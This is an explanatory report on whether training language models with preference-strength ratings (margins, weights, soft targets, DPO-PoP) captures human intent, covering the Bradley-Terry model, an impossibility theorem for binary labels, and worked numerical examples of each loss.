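# Does preference strength capture what people intend? Margin-aware training and alignment with human intent

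## What is preference strength, and why might it matter to training?

Preference strength is how much better a person judges one answer to be than another. It matters to training because developers teach language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. Most training methods use only the person's choice, but a smaller group also uses the strength of the preference. Some of the researchers who design these methods have argued that the resulting models follow human wishes more faithfully. Whether they are right depends on what people mean when they call an answer "much better" and on how training uses that judgment.

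### How models learn from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of writing. At that stage, it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still being revised in November 2026) divides post-training into instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, where it learns from comparisons; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. Most recent innovation has been in training on checkable tasks. Preference tuning is used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact and whether an explanation suits the person who asked.

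Developers use comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two answers. The answer an annotator marked as better is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". A chosen answer may still be wrong, because the annotator may have picked the less harmful of two wrong answers. Later work built on the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

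No team of annotators can score every answer a model produces during training, so developers build a stand-in. A reward model is a language model altered to output a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. The reward gap is the score it gives the chosen answer minus the score it gives the rejected one. To connect these scores with human choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which converts a reward gap into a probability:

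chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss, which is shown in the table below. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice.

| Reward gap | Chance of being chosen | Loss |
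|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

Each extra point of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and a reward of 4 has no meaning on its own. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the gap of every pair upwards, with less force as the gap grows. It applies the same formula whether the annotator strongly preferred one response or barely preferred it.

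Once developers have a reward model, they use it to score answers written by the language model, then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with (the reference model), because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. The whole procedure, from collecting comparisons to adjusting the language model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

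RLHF is costly and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, begins from a known result: for any given reward, the language model that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β sets how heavy the penalty is. Solving that relation for the reward gives

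reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the gap. What remains, β times the logarithm of the ratio, is the implicit reward. Developers can put it straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on preference pairs directly:

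DPO loss = −log σ(implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected)

Here σ is again the logistic function. If β is 0.1, a reward gap of 1 means that the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's is about 22,000 times what it was under the reference model. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same and the chosen answer is 200 tokens long, this requires the probability of each token in the chosen answer to rise by only about 5%.

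### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Suppose someone asks an assistant to scale a pancake recipe from four people to six, and one answer gives the right quantities in a tidy list. If the other answer gives the same quantities in a paragraph, most cooks would call the list slightly better. If the other answer scales everything except the milk, so that the batter comes out as a paste, the list is much better. A binary dataset records only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, so the two cases look the same even though the preference is much stronger in the second.

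Preference strength is how much more the chosen answer is worth to the person than the rejected one. It differs from how sure the person feels and from how many others would agree. For example, everyone might pick the tidy list over the paragraph without caring much which they got.

Real data show the same contrast. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. In one pair, on common data structures in programming, the rejected answer was only a spreadsheet error message, and the annotator's figure was 6.34. In another, on the phrase "nuclear family", both answers were accurate but the chosen one was somewhat more formal and informative, and the figure was 0.13. Without those numbers, each pair counts as one win. Whitfill and Slocum use economists' terms, calling feedback ordinal if it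 records only which answer is better and cardinal if it also records by how much.

Developers often collect information about preference strength and then discard it. Anthropic's early annotators marked their choices on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced the marks to a binary signal before training. Lambert describes this reduction as the most common practice. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used preference strength to train its chat models. Annotators chose between two answers and then marked the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's researchers turned more than a million such comparisons into chosen and rejected labels, and used the strength ratings to set a margin. The margin is subtracted from the reward gap inside the loss, so the gap must be larger before the loss becomes small. This report uses "margin-aware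 training" to mean any training on preference pairs that uses preference strength, whether as a margin, a weight or a target.

There are sound technical reasons to train on preference strength. A model cannot satisfy every pair at once, and when two pairs conflict, binary labels give the training algorithm no reason to favour the edible pancakes over the tidy list. Whitfill and Slocum base their case on this. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that the usual loss treats the annotator's choice as certain, a target that only an infinite reward gap could meet, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model a slight preference should correspond to a probability not far above 50%. Pushing such pairs towards certainty risks overfitting, in which a model memorises accidents of its training data. Both arguments are about making better use of preference data,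 and a further argument is needed to show that the preferences reflect what people intend.

### The claim of "more faithful alignment"

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) make that larger claim in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They propose showing an annotator two preference pairs and asking which of the two preferences is stronger. In the abstract of the October 2025 version, they argue that modelling preference strength can lead to "more faithful alignment", where alignment is the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people want from it.

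The phrase does not appear in the abstract of the later, peer-reviewed version. There the authors claim that their method improves "generative performance" (the quality of the answers a model writes) over other margin-based methods. In one of two settings, they claim it also improves "discriminative performance" (how well the model picks out the preferred answer in a pair). These claims are more modest and fit the experiments better, since other AI models supplied both the judgements of preference strength and most of the verdicts on quality. A test of faithfulness would need a record, separate from the comparisons, of what people originally wanted.

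Kim and colleagues describe feedback-based training as a way to align a model's outputs with human intent, and they offer finer-grained feedback as a way to improve that training. They measured performance on benchmarks, though their description makes it easy to infer that finer feedback also brings a model closer to human intent.

Intent here means what a person is trying to achieve with a request, which can differ from the answer they prefer when comparing two. This problem existed before anyone added margins to training. Ouyang and colleagues set out to train models that act on the user's intention, but their main measure was which answers their contractors preferred. They acknowledged that the contractors had not written most of the prompts and could misjudge what a user had meant from the text alone. Lambert still lists as an open question whether pairwise preferences capture what they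 are supposed to.

### Three claims that can come apart

The idea that training on ratings such as "much better" produces a model that serves people better depends on three separate claims, which papers on margin-aware training seldom distinguish.

The measurement claim is that reports of strength reflect a stable quantity in the person. If it holds, the cook who calls the list much better today will say the same next week, and will rank the same pairs in much the same order when asked to put a price on each preference instead of rating it. If the reports change with the annotator's mood or the wording of the scale, they don't reflect the stable quantity that the other claims assume.

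The intent claim is that preference strength tracks how well an answer serves what the person intends. This can be false even when preference strength is measured perfectly. For example, a student asks whether her essay is ready to hand in. One answer praises it warmly, and the other points out that the second half does not address the question. She rates the praise "much better", would say the same next week, and would pay more for it. Her preference is stable and sincere, but it favours the answer less likely to help her get the good mark she wants. Lambert notes that this kind of flattery is a known bias in preference data. Training on preference strength makes the bias worse, because a margin-aware method will push the model towards praise harder than a method that uses plain labels would.

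The training claim is that training on preference strength yields models that serve people's intent better than training on choices alone. This can be false even when the ratings are accurate. Suppose a company has cooks rate answers about recipes, and the ratings match exactly how much each answer helps. Nearly all the "much better" pairs involve wrong quantities, a mistake the company's current model no longer makes. The mild preferences involve mistakes it still makes, such as not mentioning that the batter should rest. A method that favours strong preferences would focus on the mistake that is already fixed, and the finished model may be no more useful in a kitchen than one trained on choices alone, or even less useful.

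Success in training also doesn't prove the other two claims. A margin or a softened target might help by reducing overfitting, whatever the numbers behind it mean. Chittepu and colleagues saw a version of this when they replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones. One variant of their method became slightly more accurate at identifying preferred answers, though the answers it generated got worse.

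## What does a plain choice between two answers leave out?

A plain choice between two answers doesn't show how a gain on one prompt compares with a loss on another, and training often requires that comparison. Whitfill and Slocum made the most rigorous argument for collecting preference strength by proving that no training method can always find the best model from binary choices between answers.

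### The impossibility theorem

The theorem assumes a finite list of prompts and a finite list of possible answers. For each prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each answer. Someone, whom Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer, has a preference over whole models. This implies a preference over answers: one answer to a prompt is better than another if replacing the other with it improves any model. The feasible set contains the models that training could reach. The theorem states that no single algorithm can use preference pairs to find the most preferred feasible model for every feasible set and every possible preference, no matter how many pairs it has and even if all are labelled without error.

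For the proof, suppose such an algorithm exists and the feasible set contains just two models, A and B. They differ on only two prompts, with A giving the better answer to the first and B to the second. Two developers agree on which answers are better for every prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers A overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers B. They would label every preference pair identically, so the algorithm must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

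In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, a gain worth 100. Model B leaves the error in place but makes small improvements to two other answers, each worth 0.2. In binary data, A has one win and B has two, so a method that counts wins picks B, even though A is better by 99.6. Now suppose that another developer has a doctor check every medical answer, so the correction is worth only 0.3. B is now better by 0.1, but the win counts are the same, so no rule that uses only those counts can pick the better model in both cases.

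The theorem matters only where there is a trade-off between prompts. If training could reach a model with the best answer to every prompt, binary labels would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a real DPO run by tracking the loss on 100 pairs kept out of training. The average loss fell, but the loss rose on 27% of the pairs. This is consistent with trade-offs, but overfitting can also raise the loss on some pairs without improving others. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that any given algorithm will fail for some preference, but not how often that happens in practice or how serious the failure is.

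A companion theorem shows that cardinal data would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the preference over models meets the standard conditions of expected-utility theory, the economists' account of rational choice under uncertainty. The preference must rank any two models, contain no cycles, have no sudden jumps, and stay the same when both models are mixed with a third. Under those conditions, some set of rewards represents the preference as a sum:

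value of a model = sum, over all prompts and answers, of (probability of the answer × reward of the answer)

Multiplying all these rewards by one positive number, or adding a constant to the rewards of every answer to the same prompt, leaves the preference unchanged. Otherwise, the preference determines the rewards completely. Neither change affects the ratios between reward gaps, even when the gaps belong to different prompts. Those ratios determine trade-offs, but an error-free binary label gives only the direction of a gap.

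Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring the strength of each preference by asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. If a reward model fits those amounts for every prompt and every pair of answers, the feasible model with the highest total reward is the most preferred one. This guarantee requires data on every possible pair, which no real dataset contains. It also requires value to be linear in money, so that a $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements.

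### Can choice frequencies supply the strengths?

Defenders of ordinary RLHF can reply that the theorem assumes annotators who never waver. Real annotators do waver, and how often they do may reveal the strength of their preferences. Reversing the Bradley-Terry formula turns a choice frequency into a reward gap:

gap = log(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B)

Each probability corresponds to exactly one gap, so, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains, a complete set of choice probabilities determines all the gaps. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, as a result, noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. If an annotator makes more mistakes on closer pairs, the error rates reveal how far apart the answers are, while error-free choices reveal only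 their order.

Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the usual assumption that the annotator has a fixed value for each answer and every judgment adds random errors from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic curve. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this as one choice among several. The choice affects the strengths. With logistic noise, the gap in value for a pair on which people agree 99.9% of the time is 6.3 times as large as for a pair on which they agree 75% of the time. With errors from a normal distribution, it is 4.6 times as large.

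A more basic problem is that annotators typically compare a given pair only once, as Whitfill and Slocum note. The observed frequency is then 0% or 100%, and the formula returns an infinite gap.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) explains how a reward model may learn something about strength anyway. A neural network tends to give similar answers similar scores, so a label on one pair affects its scores for many other pairs. The researchers tested this on simulated choices, where they knew the true values. In each of 100 runs, they trained a small network on 50 comparisons, then measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps. A correlation of 0 means the network learned nothing about strength, and 1 is perfect.

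Training on choices alone gave an average correlation of 0.53 when the simulated chooser never made a mistake. The frequencies of error-free choices don't reveal preference strength, so the network must have inferred it from how values varied across similar items. A method that also used simulated response times reached 0.67.

This result weakens the theorem as a guide to practice, because the theorem allows for any pattern of preferences and real preferences have regularities that a network can partly learn. But the simulation was a favourable case, since a neural network had generated the true values and any item could be paired with any other. Annotators of language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, it contains no information about how the two scales relate.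 If annotators find code harder to judge, their choices will be closer to 50%, and the Bradley-Terry model will estimate smaller differences in value between programs.

Even if every comparison were repeated thousands of times, the frequencies would still partly measure how easy it is to see which answer is better. Whitfill and Slocum describe two answers, one containing an obvious spelling mistake and the other dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer a corrected version of either, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two corrections as equally important.

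*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) discusses a similar objection that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in a letter about human choice. A boy slightly prefers a pony to a bicycle, and slightly prefers a better bicycle to the pony, but he always picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitating. If he follows each slight preference 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gaps are 0.2 each and add up to 0.4, so he should pick the better bicycle over the ordinary one only about 60% of the time. The bicycles are easy to compare because they are so alike, as are an answer with a typo and the same answer without it.

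*GOPO* (2026) describes a training method that uses only the order of the rewards because their sizes are unreliable. This avoids relying on false preference strengths, but it doesn't provide the information needed to weigh one prompt against another.

### Testing Bradley-Terry against reported values

Whitfill and Slocum also used their willingness-to-pay data to test the Bradley-Terry model, which they argue implies a logistic distribution of values. After they adjusted for differences between annotators, the reported amounts were more peaked than a logistic distribution and had thinner tails.

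This is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry. The model's logistic curve describes the noise in people's judgments of a pair. It doesn't determine how the true gap between answers varies across pairs, which depends on which answers the researchers paired. A dataset of nearly identical answers would produce sharply peaked values even if every annotator fitted the model perfectly. A better test would have people judge the same pairs many times, then check whether their choice frequencies follow the logistic curve as the stated preference strength rises.

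In their other test, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the choices with DPO and another on the amounts, with a loss that fits them directly. They then measured how well each model's reward gaps predicted the amounts for pairs neither model had trained on. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. They reason that the errors would have been similar if the amounts were just noise, or if the choices had already captured the preference strengths.

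That reasoning holds only if the two models' predictions are on comparable scales. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the amounts before training to match the standard deviation of Bradley-Terry models. They report no further adjustment to the two models' predictions for the test. Even with matched spreads, squared error favours a model trained to minimise it, because such training shrinks uncertain predictions towards the average. DPO's training objective does not reward shrinking its gaps in this way.

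The table shows how much this could matter, assuming that the amounts and the predictions both average zero, the amounts have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The rescaled predictions contain the same information as the originals.

| Standard deviation of predicted gaps | Squared error | Error after best rescaling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 35% |
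| 1.5 | 2.35 | 0.91 | 61% |
| 2 | 3.80 | 0.91 | 76% |

If the spreads were equal and the correlation wasn't negative, rescaling could at most halve the error, so a 55.92% reduction would point to some real gain from the amounts. If DPO's gaps were 1.5 times as spread out, rescaling alone could account for the whole reduction. The result therefore doesn't show how much information about strength the choices lacked. The correlation that Kaufmann and colleagues used would be a fairer measure, because multiplying all of a model's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change it.

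### Binary questions that do reveal strength

The theorem rules out binary choices between answers to a single prompt, but not every binary question. A person can reveal how strong a preference is by answering a yes-or-no question that compares one improvement with another.

Gambles do this. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a user asks a medical question or an essay question, and the developer must choose between two models. One gives a correct medical answer and a clumsy essay, the other a dangerous medical answer and a polished essay. In expected-utility theory, where *u* is the value of an outcome, the developer chooses the first model if

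½*u*(correct) + ½*u*(clumsy) > ½*u*(dangerous) + ½*u*(polished)

Rearranging gives

*u*(correct) − *u*(dangerous) > *u*(polished) − *u*(clumsy)

A single choice shows which of two improvements is worth more, and varying the odds of getting the better one shows how much more. If the medical correction is worth 100 and the polish 0.2, a developer should be indifferent between getting the polish for certain and a 1-in-500 chance of the correction. Ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range of odds, would narrow that chance to between 1 in 512 and 1 in 341.

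Economists have known since the 1940s that consistent choices between gambles determine utilities, except for the choice of zero and unit. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that constructing a cardinal utility function requires preferences over gambles. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in reward learning, such choices determine the reward except for its scale and some adjustments that don't affect which behaviour is best.

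Choosing between whole models works the same way, since each model is a set of answers to prompts that may or may not come up. Whitfill and Slocum relied on this in one of their experiments, where they asked annotators to choose between two models and used those choices to judge the training methods. The models differed on only three prompts. Whitfill and Slocum write that choosing between two real assistants might take an annotator weeks.

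People have long objected to reading strength of preference from gambles. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the axioms of expected-utility theory describe attitudes to risk, so calling the resulting gaps in utility "strength of preference" requires further assumptions. This matters for learning how much more one answer is worth to somebody, but less for choosing a model, because that choice is itself a gamble on which prompts and answers will come up. The rewards in Whitfill and Slocum's theorems come from these same axioms, so their companion theorem works only if the amounts people say they would pay match the utilities their gambles would reveal.

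Gambles are also hard to use in practice. When Davidson, Suppes and Siegel ran experiments of this kind in the 1950s, they needed an event that people treated as a 50–50 chance. According to Baccelli and Mongin, people had preferences between heads and tails, so the experimenters had dice engraved with the nonsense syllables "ZEJ" and "ZOJ".

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, found a way to measure utility without relying on chance. They imagine giving a housewife a toaster and a waxer, then offering to swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which swap is the bigger improvement. They prove that comparisons of this kind that obey eleven axioms determine her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

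Finding equal steps can turn an ordering of differences into numbers. If going from a poor answer to a fair one is as big an improvement as going from the fair one to a good one, then going from poor to good is worth two steps. A long chain of equal steps can serve as a ruler for measuring other improvements. Chittepu and colleagues propose collecting this kind of comparison by asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger.

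Suppes and Winet also allow comparisons based on money, but they assume much less about it than Whitfill and Slocum do. A person only has to pay more for a bigger improvement, not an amount proportional to its value. However, their axioms make a strong assumption about the items, that between any two there is a third midway in value. A set of six appliances can't meet this requirement. A finite set of answers would usually give only upper and lower limits on each strength. In the running example, measuring the medical correction in steps the size of the essay improvement would take a chain of 500 steps.

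The 1955 axioms also ignore direction, so moving from the toaster to the waffle iron counts as the same difference as moving back. Baccelli and Mongin object that this makes little sense for preferences, though they note that later axioms corrected it. In a preference pair, the annotator's choice already gives the direction.

### Whose preference does the theorem serve?

The swaps between appliances also assume that the value of one good doesn't depend on the other. Suppes and Winet observe that the housewife is choosing between pairs of goods, and that adding their separate utilities makes sense only if the goods neither complement nor compete with each other. Whitfill and Slocum must assume the same independence between prompts. This assumption fails if, for example, a developer wants a model to give consistent advice when users phrase the same question in two ways. The value of each answer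 then depends on the other, so pricing the answers separately cannot capture it.

The theorem also applies to a single, coherent preference. Whitfill and Slocum use the developer's preference to avoid combining the views of people who disagree. In practice, hired annotators state the amounts, so the guarantee holds for the developer only if the annotators value answers as the developer would.

Neither theorem requires that the preferred answers help the person asking. Suppose we train on the preference of the student who would pay more for praise than for useful criticism, instead of the developer's. The amounts she would pay can satisfy every condition of the companion theorem. The procedure will then favour the model that praises her, which is the best model by the theorem's definition.

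## How do training methods use preference strength?

Training methods use preference strength to decide how hard, or how far, to push apart the scores of two answers. The strength can enter the loss as a margin, a weight or a target for the reward gap. A newer method uses only a judgment of which of two preferences is stronger, with no numerical ratings. The choice of method matters most when a label is wrong or when people disagree.

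In the formulas below, *g* is the reward gap, *m* is the preference strength and σ is the logistic function. Ordinary reward models and plain DPO use the same loss, −log σ(*g*), so most changes to it work for both.

### Margins, weights and targets

The oldest of these methods for language models subtracts the strength from the gap:

loss with a margin = −log σ(*g* − *m*)

*Llama 2* gave each of its four ratings a fixed margin. Its larger setting used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest rating to the weakest. Where annotators score answers one at a time, Lambert suggests using the difference between two scores as the margin, so a 5 and a 2 give a margin of 3.

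Subtracting a margin shifts the loss curve to the right. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a tie without a margin. Training therefore keeps widening the gap after it reaches 3, but with less and less force. Meta's researchers found that margins drove reward scores towards the extremes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that they dropped the margin from their next generation of models because it helped less as the data grew.

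Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) added the margin to DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* and gave it a probabilistic meaning. They use the Gumbel-noise form of the Bradley-Terry model to prove that σ(*g* − *m*) is the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one by more than *m*. For example, at a gap of *g* = 1, the chosen answer has a 73% chance of winning but only a 12% chance of winning by more than 3. Their method, ODPO, raises the probability of winning by more than the margin, while plain DPO raises the probability of winning at all.

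A margin has the same units as the reward, so its size matters. In DPO with β at 0.1, a gap of 3 multiplies the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by about ten trillion, instead of the 22,000 for a gap of 1. Amini and colleagues therefore set the margin with an adjustable constant α:

*m* = α × *f*(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Here *f* is any increasing function, and setting α to zero gives plain DPO. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, faced a similar problem when training a reward model on several datasets with different rating scales. It scaled all the margins to between 0 and 1 to keep training stable.

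Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm, where it acts as a weight:

loss with a weight = −*m* × log σ(*g*)

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) uses a scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. Annotators marked each choice as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), and the researchers averaged and rounded the three most similar marks for each pair. A pair with a strength of 3 then counts as if it appeared three times in the data. The weight doesn't specify how far apart the scores should be. Doubling every weight has much the same effect as taking larger training steps, so only the ratios between weights matter. NVIDIA's follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), came with reward models trained in the same way.

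Strength can also be the value that the gap should reach. Whitfill and Slocum do this in cardinal DPO, the method they used to fit the amounts that annotators said they would pay:

squared-error loss = (*g* − *m*)²

The loss is zero when the gap equals the amount, and it rises on either side. Whitfill and Slocum point out that Gao and colleagues used the same regression in 2024, but with strengths from a reward model instead of people.

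Kim and colleagues use a gentler target. They convert the strength into a probability, *p* = σ(γ*m*), where γ is a scaling constant that they tune on held-out data, and train the model to match it:

soft-target loss = −*p* log σ(*g*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*g*)

With γ at 1, a strength of 1 gives a target probability of 73%, and a strength of 3 gives 95%. The loss is lowest when the gap equals γ*m*, so this method also has a finite target gap that is proportional to the strength.

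### What each loss does to one strong pair

An annotator comparing the two pancake recipes, one of which gets the milk wrong, might mark the correct recipe "much better", a strength of 3. The table shows each loss's push on the reward gap at three points in training. The push is the negative of the loss's gradient (its slope) with respect to the gap, so a positive push widens the gap and a negative push narrows it.

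| Loss | Push on the gap | At a gap of −5 | At a gap of 1 | At a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | σ(−*g*) | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Margin | σ(3 − *g*) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 3σ(−*g*) | 2.98 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Squared error | 2(3 − *g*) | 16 | 4 | −4 |
| Soft target, γ = 1 | σ(3) − σ(*g*) | 0.95 | 0.22 | −0.04 |

At a gap of 1, the model mildly favours the correct recipe. The margin and the weight have almost the same effect here, each pushing about three times as hard as plain DPO. At a gap of 5, plain DPO pushes very little. The weight still pushes three times as hard as that, while the margin pushes about 18 times as hard. Squared error pulls the gap back down towards 3, and the soft target does the same very gently.

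A gap of −5 means that the model strongly favors the answer the annotator rejected. The model may be badly wrong, or the label may be wrong. Suppose the annotator clicked the wrong button, and the model has learned from other recipes that the milk matters. Squared error then pushes the model with a force of 16 towards the recipe that makes paste.

Developers choose a separate step size for each loss, so the rows of the table are not directly comparable. A fairer test is how much more harm a mistaken label does when the annotator marks it "much better" instead of "slightly better". At a gap of −5, the stronger label does almost no extra harm with a margin, because the push can never exceed 1 and is already close to 1 for a slight preference. With a weight, the harm triples. With squared error, the push grows by a third, from 12 to 16, but it has no upper limit, so a badly mistaken amount on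 a pair the model has learned well can outweigh many correct ones.

Wang and colleagues expect weighting pairs by preference strength to make training more robust to labelling errors overall, because they think annotators make fewer mistakes about strong preferences. Suppose half the pairs have a strength of 1 and 20% of their labels are wrong, while the other half have a strength of 3 and 5% are wrong. Wrong labels then make up 12.5% of the data but only 8.75% of the total weight. The advantage disappears if strong labels are wrong as often as slight ones. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed more often when the answers were clearly different, which gives the assumption some support, though annotators can also agree on a mistake.

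Their case against margins is weaker. Wang and colleagues note that a pair with a gap of 1 and a margin of 3 has a loss of 2.13 even though the model ranks the answers correctly, and they suggest that such a high loss could drive the model away from its correct prediction. But the margin always pushes the gap up, so it can't reverse that pair's ranking. The drawback is that training keeps widening the gap for a pair the model already ranks correctly, perhaps at the expense of other pairs. Among the losses in the table, only squared error and the soft target can push a correctly ranked pair's gap down, and only when the gap exceeds the target.

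### When labels conflict

The losses also differ in the gap they would reach if training could run to completion. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and 20% prefer B. The best gap is where the pushes from the two groups balance. For plain DPO, that gap is log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts back to 80%.

If everyone's preference has the same strength, a weight multiplies both pushes by the same number and the balance stays at 1.39. A margin moves it. With a margin of 1 for every label, whichever way it points, the pushes balance when

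0.8 × σ(1 − *g*) = 0.2 × σ(1 + *g*)

If 80% of annotators prefer one response to another, the best reward gap without a margin is 1.39, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts back to 80%. With a margin of 1 on every label, the majority's labels still push to widen the gap at that point with a strength of 0.32, while the minority's push to narrow it with a strength of 0.18. The two balance at a gap of 2.15, which the formula converts to 90%. A developer who reads probabilities from a reward model trained with margins will therefore overestimate how many people agree. If annotators split evenly, the best gap remains zero at any margin, as long as the margin is the same for both groups' labels.

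Margins work differently when they come from scores for the individual answers, as they can in ODPO. Suppose A scores one point more than B, *f* leaves the difference unchanged, and α is 1. The margin is then 1 when an annotator picks A and −1 when an annotator picks B. The balance point moves by exactly 1, to 2.39. Plain DPO would reach the same result with a reference model that already gave high-scoring answers a higher probability.

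Weights do change the balance between A and B when one side feels more strongly. The next table compares the example above, in which every preference is slight, with one in which 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. Slight preferences have a strength of 1 and strong ones a strength of 3.

| Loss | Best gap: 80% slightly prefer A, 20% slightly prefer B | Best gap: 60% slightly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B |
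|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Margin | 2.15 | 0.40 |
| Weight | 1.39 | −0.69 |
| Squared error | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Soft target, γ = 1 | 0.57 | −0.17 |

In the second case, the weight, squared error and soft target all favour B, while the margin still favours A. At a gap of zero, the majority's total push under the margin loss is 0.6 × σ(1) = 0.44, and the minority's is 0.4 × σ(3) = 0.38. Raising the minority's margin further would add little, because each label's push is limited to 1 and the minority's total therefore can't exceed 0.4. Two teams could train on the same ratings, both describe their method as using preference strength, and end up with models that rank the two answers in opposite orders.

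Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, reaches a related conclusion by algebra. Many methods with different names are equivalent to plain DPO, but a loss that gives different weights to different pairs for the same prompt is not. Real datasets seldom contain hundreds of labels for one pair, so in practice the balancing happens among similar pairs, whose scores tend to rise and fall together in a neural network.

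### Using one preference as the margin for another

All the losses above need a number for each preference. Chittepu and colleagues avoid this with DPO-PoP, which trains on their comparisons between preferences. The two pairs can have different prompts, and the one with the stronger preference should have the larger reward gap. The method uses the weaker pair's current gap as a lower bound, by making it the margin for the stronger pair:

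loss = −log σ(gap of stronger pair − stop[clip(gap of weaker pair)])

Suppose an annotator's preference for the pancake recipe with the right milk over the alternative is stronger than their preference for the tidy list over the paragraph. If the model's gap is 1 for the milk pair and 0.8 for the list pair, the milk pair gets a margin of 0.8. The push to widen the milk pair's gap is then 0.45, compared with 0.27 under plain DPO. If the list pair's gap later grows to 2, the milk pair's margin grows with it.

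The "stop" in the formula is a stop-gradient, which treats the margin as a fixed number when computing updates to the model. Each comparison therefore trains the model only on the stronger pair. Without the stop-gradient, training could reduce the loss by shrinking the list pair's gap, even until the model preferred the paragraph.

The "clip" keeps the margin between zero and a maximum that the developer sets. Chittepu and colleagues added it because without it the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. This instability likely arises because the same pair can be the stronger one in one comparison and the weaker one in another, so as its gap grows in the first, the margin rises in the second. If the model ranks the weaker pair wrongly, that pair's gap is negative, so the clip sets the margin to zero, which leaves plain DPO. For further stability, the researchers calculate margins with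 a copy of the model that changes slowly because its parameters are a running average of the original's. Training took 1.24 times as long as DPO for the same number of steps.

The lower bound depends on the model's estimate for the weaker pair. If the model overestimates how much better the tidy list is, the milk pair gets too large a margin, even if the annotator compared the two preferences correctly. The bound is also soft, since the loss gets smaller as the stronger pair's gap passes the margin but doesn't force the gap to exceed it.

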